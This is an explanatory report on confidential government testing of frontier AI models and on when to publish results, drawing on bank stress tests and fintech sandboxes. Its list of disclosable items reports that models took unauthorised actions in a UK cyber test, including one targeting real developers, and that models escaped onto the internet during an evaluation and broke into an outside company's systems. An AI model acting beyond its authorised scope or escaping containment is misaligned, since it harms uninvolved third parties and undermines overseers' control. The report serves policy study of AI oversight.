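# Confidential testing of AI systems and public knowledge of dangerous capabilities

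## What supervised testing is and who sees the results

Governments now test many of the most capable AI models, but they publish only part of what they find. In an early example from May 2024, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, reported test results for five language models that the public was already using. AISI (2024) identified the models only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, and reported that several of them answered expert questions in chemistry and biology about as well as people with PhD-level training. Each developer received detailed findings on its own model.

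### Sandboxes and pre-deployment tests

Supervised testing is the testing of a product by a public authority or under its supervision, before or during a limited release. For AI systems it takes two forms, the regulatory sandbox and pre-deployment testing, which differ in who does the testing and what the authority wants to learn.

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a firm tries out a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. The idea came from British financial regulation, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 applies it to AI. According to Marcelin, in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a firm in such a sandbox may develop, train and test its system, sometimes in real-world conditions, under a written plan. National authorities run the sandboxes, mainly to check whether the system complies with the Act. Firms join voluntarily. The Act as adopted required each member state to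 have at least one sandbox in operation by 2 August 2026, either alone or jointly with other states. In August 2025 only Spain had one running, with 12 high-risk AI systems in it. The Act's definition doesn't specify how long "limited time" is, so the length depends on the plan. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the firm did in the sandbox, the results and the lessons learned.

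In the pre-deployment testing described here, a government institute itself tests an AI model to find out what it can do before the developer releases it. Britain's institute, AISI, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The American one is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026. *How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations* (Buckley, 2024) explains that AISI is not a regulator and that the company that built a model decides whether to release it.

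Developers take part voluntarily in both countries. Britain had announced no mandatory testing by August 2026, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, although AI minister Kanishka Narayan had told Parliament in July that legislation could eventually play a part. A test lasts from a few days to several weeks. In the US, a June 2026 executive order asks developers to give the government 30 days of access to certain models before other trusted partners receive them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

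### What the testers look for

The institutes mainly look for dangerous capabilities, abilities that could help cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that it did significantly better than earlier models in simulated multi-step attacks. According to The Decoder's summary, when testers told the model to attack and gave it access to a vulnerable network, it found and exploited the security holes on its own, work that takes human experts days.

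Safeguards are measures that stop a model's users from using its dangerous capabilities. Anthropic released a later model in two forms with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it. Anthropic explained this difference in the model's system card, the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. A system card is the developer's own account, even where it covers the same subjects as a government test.

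### One pre-deployment test from start to finish

A test begins with an agreement. The UK government has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, and AISI wrote that all of them include commitments to work with the institute. In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

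Such an agreement does not guarantee access to the next model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI in early September 2026. Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British testers until US authorities had tested them. A senior official called this standing policy for every new frontier model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Washington dropped the request in October. Narayan said he was "very confident" of future access but would not promise that it would last. He told Bloomberg that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (quoted in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, Stan, 2026).

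AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which draws on the institute's first year, gives the fullest description of the next steps. Before the model arrives, AISI writes down the methods, the scoring rules and the kind of headline statement it expects to make, and drafts the report. It calls this "preregistration". The purpose is to maintain quality under time pressure, and AISI mentions no public register where outsiders could see that a test was coming.

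AISI asks for the version of the model that the developer intends to release and for a "helpful only" version, without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. It also wants to switch safeguards on and off, train the model further on particular tasks, and talk regularly with the developer's own testers. Developers frequently supply the American centre, too, with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. AISI gives each company and each test a code name, and divides its staff into groups that see only what their role requires.

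The tests run in tiers. Automated tests come first and take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. They include banks of questions and "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. If the results suggest a relevant jump over earlier models, AISI moves to a tier with more manual work, which takes another week or two. For the most serious findings, it can add several weeks of work by outside experts or a study of whether people do a task better with the model than with an internet search alone. Safeguard tests measure how hard a user must work to get an answer that the model should refuse. AISI described the tiers as an ideal it was still working towards, and it did not claim that its tests reach the limit of what a model can do. A well-resourced attacker might get more out of the same model, so a reassuring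 result is weaker evidence than an alarming one.

AISI aims to report its findings to the developer before release, while the developer can still make changes. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes companies using such findings to strengthen their safeguards. The developer then decides whether to release the model, to whom, and with which restrictions. AISI does not certify models as safe, because it considers the science not yet mature enough.

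Publication, the last step, varies most. The institute may publish a result with the model's name, as it did for Claude Mythos Preview, publish without names, as in May 2024, or say nothing. AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year, so the May 2024 results, which identified five models only by colour, cannot have covered all of that work. In the US, publication has stopped altogether, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

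### Five things an authority can disclose

"Publishing the test" can mean several different things, and an authority can release one of them while holding back the rest.

- That a test took place. In January 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether AISI had received early access to the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had to Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Narayan's reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested". The American centre has given a total, more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that were still unreleased.
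- The method. AISI keeps the details of its tests confidential so that nobody can prepare a model for them, though it gives away the software on which it runs them. In November 2026 the US government declined to hand over key documents on its voluntary testing framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.
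- The result. This can be a score, a comparison with earlier models or a verdict in words, and it can come with or without the model's name.
- The decision that followed. Usually this is the developer's choice, such as Anthropic's two forms of one model. Governments sometimes decide too: the Congressional Research Service mentions that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.
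- Any harm during testing. Between 25 and 28 July 2026 AISI ran seven models through 122 attempts to attack imitation corporate networks. It found 19 actions that nobody had authorised, in 10 of the runs, and Mythos 5 went as far as targeting real software developers, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported. Companies' own tests have gone wrong as well. OpenAI disclosed that month that its models had escaped onto the internet during an evaluation and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company outside the test.

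The last item is easy to overlook because a test report normally covers the model, not the test. Testing can harm people who never agreed to take part, and they have a claim to be told about it, whether or not scores should be published.

### Five audiences

The audiences are the developer, the authority that ran the test, other authorities, selected defenders and researchers, and the public.

The developer learns a good deal about its own model but, as far as the May 2024 post indicates, gets no special information about its competitors' models. AISI also limits what the developer learns about the tests of its own model. It asks companies to guarantee that they will not log its test questions, and it tries to share enough for a company to trust the result and fix the problem without revealing the full method. It was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that touch on national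 security. The authority sees the most, although, because of its internal groups, many of its staff do not see everything.

Other authorities may belong to the same government or a foreign one. Evaluators from across the US government can join CAISI's tests, some of which take place in classified settings. Britain and the US have agreed to test models jointly, but the episode of September 2026 shows how quickly one government can ask developers to deny the other access.

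Defenders are the people who secure software and networks, and they can use a warning before the public gets it. They include the trusted partners who receive Mythos 5 and researchers admitted by a developer or an authority. The June 2026 executive order also provides for trusted partners, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no published criteria determine who qualifies.

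The public includes customers, journalists, most academics and most members of a legislature. In May 2024, AISI told the public that it had run a test and described much of the method, including the number of questions, but it did not publish the questions it had commissioned. It published the results without naming the models. The models were already on the market, so AISI had no release decision to report. Its post does not mention any harm during testing, so readers cannot tell whether any occurred.

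### The case for confidentiality and the case for disclosure

Supporters of confidentiality argue that it gives the authority better access. Under a voluntary system, the authority sees only what developers agree to share. The most useful things to see, a model without its safeguards and the inner workings of those safeguards, are also what a company would least like made public. AISI has said that its evaluations benefited from non-public details of this kind from Anthropic and OpenAI, in joint work to find and repair weaknesses. Supporters also argue that a developer could train a model to pass published tests, and that attackers could use a weakness published before it was repaired. On this view, a private warning that gets a weakness fixed before release protects people better than a public report after which the developer stops cooperating.

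Critics answer that outsiders cannot catch a closed system's mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists points out that, under the June 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for a model's cyber capabilities and decides which models meet it. Secrecy also makes political pressure harder to detect. After former officials told the Associated Press that staff of the American centre had been asked to report informally to the White House, some critics worried that its findings could be altered or muted in deference to the industry. AISI says the public benefits from testing partly because it provides an independent check on companies' claims, but people cannot rely on a check whose result they never see. They cannot tell whether a model passed a government's tests, alarmed everyone who saw the results, or was never tested by a government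 at all.

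## What secrecy gains and what it hides

Governments and developers give five reasons for keeping test results confidential: to protect trade secrets, encourage candour, keep firms willing to volunteer, keep the tests valid, and avoid spreading dangerous information. Each reason applies to a different part of what an authority could publish, and some are much stronger than others.

### What confidentiality protects

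Protecting trade secrets is the most familiar reason for secrecy and, from the public's point of view, probably the weakest. A detailed report might show a competitor how a developer built its safeguards. But in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, a draft paper about bank tests, Goldstein and Sapra (2012) point out that competitors gain what the disclosing firm loses, and conclude that the cost to society "could be small or even non-existent". Their argument assumes that it doesn't matter who gains, which a government worried about foreign rivals would dispute. It also ignores future research, since firms invest less in discoveries they expect to lose to competitors. Neither objection has much force against publishing a headline score, because a score doesn't show anyone how to build anything.

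Candour matters because an examiner learns more from a firm that volunteers its problems than from one that only answers questions. Bank regulators have long used this argument. *Disclosure of stress test results*, a working paper that models the argument economically, reports their view that publication could have a "chilling effect" on frank exchanges with bankers. *The costs and benefits of bank supervisory disclosure* also warns that releasing the results of routine annual examinations could make it harder for supervisors to collect information. An AI institute depends on candour when it asks, for instance, how a developer's own testers got past the safeguards.

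Willingness to volunteer is a separate matter, because a firm can refuse the test altogether, as Anthropic did in Britain in September 2026.

Developers could train their models on published tests, which would make the results less valid. This is a good reason to keep questions and answer keys secret until the authority retires them, but it is hardly a reason to keep the scores secret.

That leaves information hazards. The philosopher Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined them as risks that arise from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguished several forms:

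- A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In an AI test, the exact prompts that defeat a safeguard would be an example.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a skilled person can work out alone, such as the type of trick that the prompts used.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public. An attacker has countless options to search through, and a report that singles out the most promising one shortens the search.

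On this account, even publishing a bare score poses some risk, because learning that something is possible encourages others to try it. Bostrom also warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, since an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the secret is valuable. He didn't try to measure how common or serious these harms are, or to weigh them against the benefits of information, so his typology isn't enough to decide whether to publish any particular result.

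### What it hides

The most obvious drawback of secrecy is that developers can advertise good results while bad ones stay hidden. Customers may then choose a model that did badly in a test they never heard of.

Secrecy also lets testing errors survive, since outsiders can't catch them and the developer has little reason to complain about an error that makes its system look good. The published version of Goldstein and Sapra's paper (2013) counts outside scrutiny as a reason to publish bank stress test results even when investors learn nothing new about the banks. Once the results are published, people can question how credible the tests are and what supervisors did about the banks that failed.

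Secrecy can also lead regulators to favour firms even when no one is corrupt. *Disclosure of stress test results* presents a model in which a regulator that keeps its findings secret has to be lenient to get truthful answers, because a bank that expects harsh treatment will not admit to trouble. Lenders foresee the leniency and charge banks more for uninsured debt. If the regulator in the model publishes its findings instead, it spends more on monitoring and sets capital requirements too high. An AI institute that relies on voluntary access has a similar reason to be lenient with the developers that grant it.

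Secrecy may also leave defenders uninformed. A hospital's security staff can't prepare for a kind of attack they don't know a model can carry out. How much this matters depends on what attackers know. Before a model is released, secrecy may keep both sides ignorant. After release, attackers can find out by trying, and secrecy mainly disadvantages defenders who lack the time or skill to run their own tests.

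### A sum for publishing one item

These gains and costs fit into a simple sum, which an authority can apply to each item separately:

*net benefit = harm averted − harm added − (chance that firms withdraw × value of future testing)*

Harm averted is the harm that customers, defenders and critics can prevent by using the information. Harm added is mostly the information hazard. The last term is the expected harm from lost participation, counting only the extra chance of withdrawal that publication causes. The numbers below are illustrative and use arbitrary units of harm.

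| Item | Harm averted | Harm added | Participation cost | Net if voluntary | Net if compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline result | 10 | 1 | 0.05 × 60 = 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Full method | 12 | 15 | 0.10 × 60 = 6 | −9 | −3 |

With these numbers, the authority should publish the headline result and keep the full method secret. Publishing the method would avert a little more harm, because outsiders could check the work, but it would cause much more harm by giving attackers instructions.

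The headline result is worth publishing until the chance of withdrawal reaches 15%, since 0.15 × 60 = 9. It also stops being worth publishing if future testing is worth more than 180 instead of 60. This second threshold is a weak point in practice because the authority that runs the tests usually also judges their value, and an authority that rates its own work highly can justify publishing almost nothing.

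If the law makes testing compulsory, firms can't withdraw, so the last term is zero. Publishing the headline result then gives 9, and publishing the full method gives −3. The method should still stay secret, because compulsory testing doesn't remove the hazard of publishing it. In practice 9 is probably too high, because a law can't easily make firms frank, even if it makes them hand over their models. Bank examinations are compulsory, and regulators still defend keeping them secret so that banks will be candid.

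The added harm can also shrink with time, which is the reasoning behind staged disclosure. If a developer repairs a weakness before the full method is published, and the repair cuts the harm of publishing it from 15 to 3, the compulsory total rises from −3 to 9.

### When silence gives a bad result away

Outsiders can sometimes work out that an unpublished result was bad, as the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981. This is now called the unravelling result. The sum leaves out such inferences because it treats an unpublished result as one that outsiders know nothing about.

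Suppose every firm has taken a test, with scores spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and each firm chooses whether to reveal its score. If none do, outsiders assume each firm scored the average, 0.5, so every firm above 0.5 gains by revealing its score. The remaining silent firms then average 0.25, so those above 0.25 reveal their scores too. This continues until only a firm with the worst possible score has nothing to gain from revealing it. No law is needed to make firms disclose, because outsiders treat silence like a bad score.

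In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not harm the business. He explained that outsiders don't know whether a manager has any information. If some firms never took a test, a firm that scored badly can stay silent, and outsiders can't tell it apart from the untested firms.

It is possible to calculate how many do. Let *p* be the share of firms that took the test. Outsiders know this share but not which firms it includes. Let *c* be the cut-off score below which a tested firm stays silent. Two groups are then silent:

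- untested firms, a share 1 − *p* of the total, whose average score would be ½
- tested firms below the cut-off, a share *pc*, whose average score is *c*/2

Outsiders credit a silent firm with the average over both groups. A firm exactly at the cut-off must gain nothing either way, so *c* has to equal that average:

*c* = [(1 − *p*) × ½ + *pc* × *c*/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pc*]

Multiplying out gives *pc*² + 2(1 − *p*)*c* − (1 − *p*) = 0, and the positive solution is

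*c* = √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*)).

| Share of firms tested | Tested firms hide scores below | Silent firms, as a share of all firms | Silent firms that are hiding a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 100% | 0 | none | none |

When half the firms have taken the test, they withhold about 41% of the scores, all from the bottom of the range. The published scores therefore average 0.71, although the true average is 0.5. Medical researchers call this distortion publication bias. A firm's silence is also weak evidence against it in this case, because 71% of silent firms have not taken the test. When nine in ten firms have taken it, most silent firms are hiding a low score, and outsiders are right to be suspicious.

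The calculation suggests a simple remedy. The authority can announce which firms it is testing before the results are in. The purpose of this registration is to stop a listed firm from passing for an untested one. The last row then applies to the listed firms, and the authority discloses nothing about its methods.

All of this depends on assumptions. Assuming that scores are evenly spread affects the numbers but not the logic, while several other assumptions don't hold for AI developers.

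The assumption that outsiders agree on the share of firms tested is doubtful, because neither Britain nor the US publishes a list of the models it has tested. A total such as the American centre's 40 evaluations doesn't identify the developers that are withholding a result. The assumption that testing is unrelated to how well a firm would score can also fail, because under a voluntary system a developer that expects a bad result can avoid the test.

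The model assumes that a firm loses nothing by disclosing its score. Suppose instead that every firm has taken the test, but revealing a score lowers a firm's payoff by 0.1. A firm at the cut-off, *c*, is then indifferent between *c* − 0.1 and the average score of silent firms, *c*/2, so the cut-off is 0.2 instead of 0. For AI developers, the loss may come from revealing a trade secret or creating a real information hazard. This gives every silent developer a respectable excuse, because outsiders can't tell whether it is protecting the public or itself.

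The model also assumes that everyone agrees on which scores are good. A high score for finding software flaws attracts some customers and alarms other people, so a developer may be happy to disclose a dangerous capability but reluctant to disclose that a safeguard failed. The model further assumes that the firm controls whether the result is published. After a government test, the authority also has the result and could publish it against the firm's wishes if their agreement allows it.

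Finally, someone has to react when a company stays silent. Investors can lower its share price within minutes, but most people who use a chatbot won't notice that a test report is missing.

Even with a legal duty to publish, firms would still decide whether to disclose by comparing the costs and benefits. Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, assumes that firms make this comparison even when they pay penalties if caught hiding information. If outsiders can't tell that a test took place, they are unlikely to catch a firm that hides it.

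### Banks: secret examinations and published tests

American banking offers a rough test of these arguments, because supervisors keep one set of findings secret and publish another. Examiners give each bank a confidential rating from 1 to 5 for its overall condition. Since 2009 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has run stress tests, which estimate how much capital a large bank would have left after a severe recession. It published results for individual banks in 2009 and has done so regularly since 2012. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made the tests and their publication compulsory.

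The comparison does not isolate the effect of publication, because stress tests and ordinary examinations measure different things. Stress tests assess how all banks would fare under the same future scenarios at the same time, whereas ordinary examinations assess one bank's current condition. Published stress tests could therefore be more useful than published examination ratings would be.

Goldstein and Sapra's published version describes four ways in which publishing test results could do harm. Banks might stop lending to a bank that the results showed to be weak. Managers might choose loans that do well in the test over loans that are good for the bank, and copy the supervisor's model of risk until every bank misses the same risks. Depositors and lenders might overreact to one bad number and start a run. Traders might stop doing their own research, which would deprive supervisors of the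 information they get from market prices.

Goldstein and Leitner (2013) argued in *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* that banks can insure one another against losses only while they don't know who will suffer them. Once test results identify the weak banks, nobody will insure them. But if lenders fear that any bank could be weak, the market may freeze until someone publishes information about the banks. In a 2015 draft, Goldstein and Leitner concluded that regulators should disclose nothing in normal times and some information in bad times. Their 2018 draft is less categorical and sets out conditions under which full disclosure, no disclosure or a simple cut-off is best.

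Goldstein and Sapra still favour publication because it promotes financial stability. They prefer publishing results for the banking system as a whole, and they want supervisors who publish bad news about one bank to announce the remedy at the same time.

The first evidence comes from the 2009 stress test, which covered the 19 largest American bank holding companies during the financial crisis. *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, 2010) studied the 18 with publicly traded shares. It measured "abnormal returns", the part of a share's price movement that its usual relationship with the market doesn't explain, over three days around each of four announcements.

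Over three days in late February, the government explained how it would supply capital to weak banks, and the Federal Reserve's chairman indicated that the government would not use the test to nationalise them. Shares in the nine banks, out of 18, that later turned out to be short of capital had an average abnormal return of 24.6% over those days, against 1.9% for the other nine. The results came out only on 7 May, so investors must already have had a good idea of which banks were weak.

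When the results came out, shares in the nine weak banks rose again, by 12.8%. This makes sense because the total shortfall was $75 billion, less than the $100–200 billion forecasters had expected. Peristiani and colleagues then used each bank's February return as a stand-in for the shortfall investors expected. When they included this in their model, banks with larger shortfalls had lower returns in May, and the model explained about 62% of the variation between banks, up from almost none. They concluded that investors knew which banks had a shortfall but not how large it was.

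The finding calls for caution because the sample is 18 banks, the stand-in is itself a share-price movement, and the authors worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the system that ran the test. The weak banks' largest gain also came before the government had published any results, when it explained what it would do with them. Even so, the finding counts against publishing only a pass or a fail, because investors had largely guessed the verdicts and the new information was in the amounts.

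A crisis is an unusual time to test disclosure, so later results matter more for routine policy. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2015), in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, studied nine disclosure dates from 2009 to 2015. The average return across banks can be zero even when investors learn something, because good news lifts some shares while bad news lowers others. The researchers therefore measured the size of each movement and ignored its direction. Tested banks' shares moved by an average of 2.75% over three days, significantly more than in the months before. The movement was larger than usual on all nine dates, and the increase was statistically significant on seven. Shares of large banks outside the tests moved by 2.38%, which suggests that investors were also learning about the industry as a whole.

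Flannery and colleagues also looked for the harms that theorists had predicted. After testing began, the banks in the original test gained six or seven stock analysts each, about four more than the general increase among large banks, and the analysts' forecasts got no worse. The researchers did not find that tested banks lent less to one another or significantly changed their mix of loans in response to the results. They acknowledge that most of the disclosures came in fairly calm years when few banks failed, and that their data could not show changes within a category of loans, where a manager trying to please the testers might make them.

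*Stress testing programs and credit risk opacity of banks*, which covers tests from 2009 to 2019, measures opacity by disagreements between credit-rating agencies. If agencies rate the same bank differently, its risks are presumably hard to see. By this measure, American banks became less opaque after the Federal Reserve published its stress test results.

The 2011 round comes closest to a test of the unravelling argument. Everyone knew which banks had taken part, but the Federal Reserve published neither individual results nor the names of banks whose plans for dividends and other payouts it had rejected. According to Flannery and colleagues, some of those banks later disclosed the rejection. That fits the argument, although securities law or the need to explain an unchanged dividend may have forced the disclosures.

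In 2020 the Federal Reserve again planned to withhold individual banks' results, this time from an analysis of the Covid-19 shock. Schoenholtz and Cecchetti objected in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows* that this would weaken the whole programme's credibility, because disclosure is the main point of a stress test.

For AI, the bank evidence mostly supports the compulsory case in the sum, where a headline result gets 9. Large banks can't withdraw from a stress test, so their experience can't show how many AI developers would leave a voluntary scheme. The bank evidence is also a poor guide to information hazards. A bank run fits Bostrom's definition, since true information can set one off. But publishing a weakness in an AI model's safeguards might teach people how to misuse the model, while publishing a capital shortfall doesn't teach anyone how to attack a bank.

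Research on bank stress tests gives less guidance on whether to publish test methods. Goldstein and Sapra argued against giving banks the full specification of the supervisor's model, because banks would then prepare for the test instead of managing their risks. Leitner and Williams (2017), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, found that secrecy deters gaming but may also deter investments that would benefit society. A bank may decide not to make a sound loan if it can't predict how the test will treat the loan.

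The Federal Reserve has since moved towards openness. In December 2024 industry associations sued for a chance to comment on its models and scenarios, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025). In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) invited public comment on both. GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models* reported that the vote was 6 to 1 and that critics feared banks would game the tests. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve published the final 2026 scenarios on its website, along with supporting models and data. It also kept banks' existing capital buffers in place until 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026), so banks had little to gain from gaming the 2026 test.

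## What fintech sandboxes report

Financial regulators have run sandboxes for much longer than AI regulators, so their sandboxes offer a better record of what the public learns from such schemes. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first in June 2016 for fintech, meaning financial products built on new technology. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, counted 73 sandboxes in 57 countries by 2021.

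### From application to final report

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes how the scheme worked in its first year. The FCA ran two six-month test periods a year, and firms applied to join one. A firm had to show that it worked in or supported British financial services, that its product was genuinely new, that consumers would benefit, that it needed the sandbox and that it was ready to test. The FCA gave each accepted firm a case officer, who helped design the test and work out which rules applied.

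Most participants were start-ups that did not yet have permission to sell financial services. The FCA usually gave them a restricted authorisation, which limited the test to the volume of business in the firm's test plan. It could also waive some of its rules or promise in writing not to take enforcement action.

Every firm needed an exit plan for stopping the test at any point with minimal harm to customers. Other protections depended on the product. Firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies often had to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. One firm promised to sell a customer's house within 90 days or lend the customer 95% of its value interest-free, and the FCA required the firm to hold extra capital to cover those loans. Qualified advisers usually checked financial advice given by software. In one test, customers received the advice immediately but were told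 not to act on it until a second message confirmed that it was suitable.

After the test, the firm wrote a final report on the results and its next steps. (In the EU's AI sandboxes, the authority writes the exit report.) The application, the test plan and the final report went to the FCA. The public got a list of the firms accepted in each round and whatever the FCA chose to publish about the scheme as a whole.

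### The 2017 figures

The FCA received 146 applications for the first two rounds, or cohorts, and accepted 50. By October 2017, 41 of those firms had tested or were still testing a product. The other nine never started, some because they couldn't secure a partner they needed.

The figures on outcomes cover only the first cohort. Of the firms accepted, 75% finished testing. About 90% of the finishers were "continuing toward a wider market launch", though some may never have launched, and at least 40% of the finishers received investment during or after the test. Both shares leave out firms that didn't finish, which makes the scheme look a little better than it was. Out of every 100 firms accepted, about 68 finished and were heading for the market, and at least 30 finished and received investment.

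The FCA published some results of individual tests. One firm sent money from Britain to South Africa in less than an hour each time, at rates that were at best 5% to 50% cheaper than the best alternative. Customers of a savings product saved significantly more than a control group, though the FCA didn't give the amount. It also reported that banks had refused accounts to several sandbox firms, and that start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance often couldn't meet the legal requirements for insurers.

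But the FCA named none of the firms, so a reader can't find out which nine never started, or which one used its exit plan because too few customers signed up. The FCA stated that every test had kept to its standard safeguards for customers, but customers can lose money even when a firm follows the rules. The FCA didn't publish how many customers took part, complained, lost money or received refunds.

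There was no comparison group either. Start-ups look for investors all the time, so some of the 40% would have found money without the sandbox. The FCA still listed the figure as an indicator that testing had helped innovators to get finance, and Out-Law repeated the claim in *Participation in the regulatory sandbox helps fintechs attract investment, says FCA*. Later totals have the same weakness. The ScaleUp Institute's *FCA Regulatory Sandbox* (2020) reports that first-cohort firms had raised £135 million and that 80% of successful applicants were still operating, but these figures are hard to judge without knowing how similar firms did elsewhere.

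### Has disclosure grown?

The FCA's *Innovation Insights*, published in 2026, covers the sandbox and the agency's other services for new firms. It has more information about applicants than the 2017 report, but less about what happened to them.

| | 2017 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Applications to the sandbox | 146 in two cohorts | about 95 in 2025 |
| Share accepted | 34% | 13% |
| Firms named in the report | none | three sandbox firms, with a link to the full list |
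| Reasons for rejecting applications | none | common reasons, by type of product |
| Share that finished testing | 75% of first cohort | none |
| Share heading for the market | about 90% of finishers | none |
| Investment | at least 40% of finishers | about £2.7 million, for one firm |
| Harm to customers | none | none |

The case studies are the main addition, and all of them are favourable. One firm, Count Finance, used the sandbox to test the accuracy of an app that gives fully automated financial advice. The case study doesn't include a figure for that accuracy, which a customer would presumably want to know.

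This comparison doesn't cover everything the FCA has disclosed, because the two reports had different purposes and the FCA published a separate assessment of its innovation work in 2019. But ten years after the sandbox opened, the FCA's main public overview of it doesn't include a completion rate. The agency plans to test more firms in groups with similar products, starting with stablecoins (digital currencies designed to hold a steady value), because this produces comparable evidence. That would make it easier for the FCA to publish results by firm, if it decided to.

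### Does admission help firms raise money?

Outsiders can check the claim about investment because the FCA publishes the names of the firms it accepts. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, looked those firms up in a commercial database of investment deals. Three of the four researchers worked at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

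The FCA tries to pick good firms, so simply comparing sandbox firms with other start-ups would be misleading. Firms entered in five cohorts between 2016 and 2019, which let Cornelli and colleagues compare firms that had already entered with firms that the FCA would accept later. Among 56 start-ups, capital raised rose by about 15% over the two years after entry. The chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, compared with an average of 6.1%. Results were similar when they compared 54 sandbox firms with 158 similar firms that never entered. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, the 2024 journal version, keeps the main estimates and adds that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

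The paper's 15% estimate is better evidence that fundraising increased than of how much it increased. If firms raise money 50% more often and the deals don't get smaller, the total should rise by about 50%. The mismatch probably arises because the researchers used the logarithm of one plus the amount raised, and in most quarters the firms raised nothing. With that many zeros, the size of the estimate depends partly on whether the amounts are in dollars or millions of dollars.

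Funding began to rise in the first quarter after a firm entered the sandbox. A test lasts two quarters, so investors were putting in money before firms had final reports to show. The effect was larger for small and young firms, and entry brought in more first-time and foreign investors, who would know the least about a firm. Cornelli and colleagues concluded that admission works partly as a "stamp of approval".

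Hellmann and colleagues, by contrast, found that start-ups did no better at raising money after entering the sandbox than before. They matched 38 sandbox start-ups with 38 fast-growing start-ups from the same industries and founding years. The sandbox firms raised money in 17.4% of quarters and the others in 12.8%. These results suggest that the FCA picks firms that were already attractive to investors.

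The two papers' findings differ less than they appear to. Hellmann and colleagues estimated that entry lowered the chance of raising money by 1.4 percentage points, but they had so few firms that the 95% confidence interval, calculated from their published figures, runs from about −8 to +6 points. That range includes the 3.1 points that Cornelli and colleagues found. It's reasonable to believe that the FCA selects stronger firms and to be unsure whether admission also helps them raise money.

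Hellmann and colleagues also found that after a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry within two or three quarters. This may be because other firms copied solutions that the regulator had already accepted. If so, the FCA's findings from a test are useful to firms outside it, which is a reason to publish more of them.

Neither study shows whether the tested products were safe or worked well, because researchers can get the firms' names but not their test results.

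### Admission as an endorsement

Fahy (2022), in *Regulator Reputation and Stakeholder Participation*, asked fintech firms why they wanted to join the FCA's regulatory sandbox. She interviewed senior managers at 21 firms, 15 of which were or had been in the sandbox, and collected 36 questionnaires. Ten of the 21 interviewees mentioned their firm's reputation. One interviewee called a place on the FCA's list "absolutely gold for a start-up". Only eight of the 36 questionnaire respondents mentioned reputation.

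Some of these firms sold products that didn't require authorisation. They joined because they had no other way to show banks and investors that a regulator had looked at their product. A couple of firms applied under pressure from investors or business partners. The interviewees told Fahy that everyone understands admission isn't an endorsement, but several of them described using it as one. Fahy calls this "pseudo-credentialisation".

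The credential has some value because, before a test starts, the FCA has judged that the product is new and likely to benefit consumers, and has helped to design the safeguards. But it makes that judgement before anyone knows how the product performs with real customers. Firms can point to the same list whether their tests went well or badly, and investors can't tell which without asking the firms themselves. The published record shows only that the FCA thought a product was worth testing, but a customer might easily take it to mean that the FCA tested the product and it worked.

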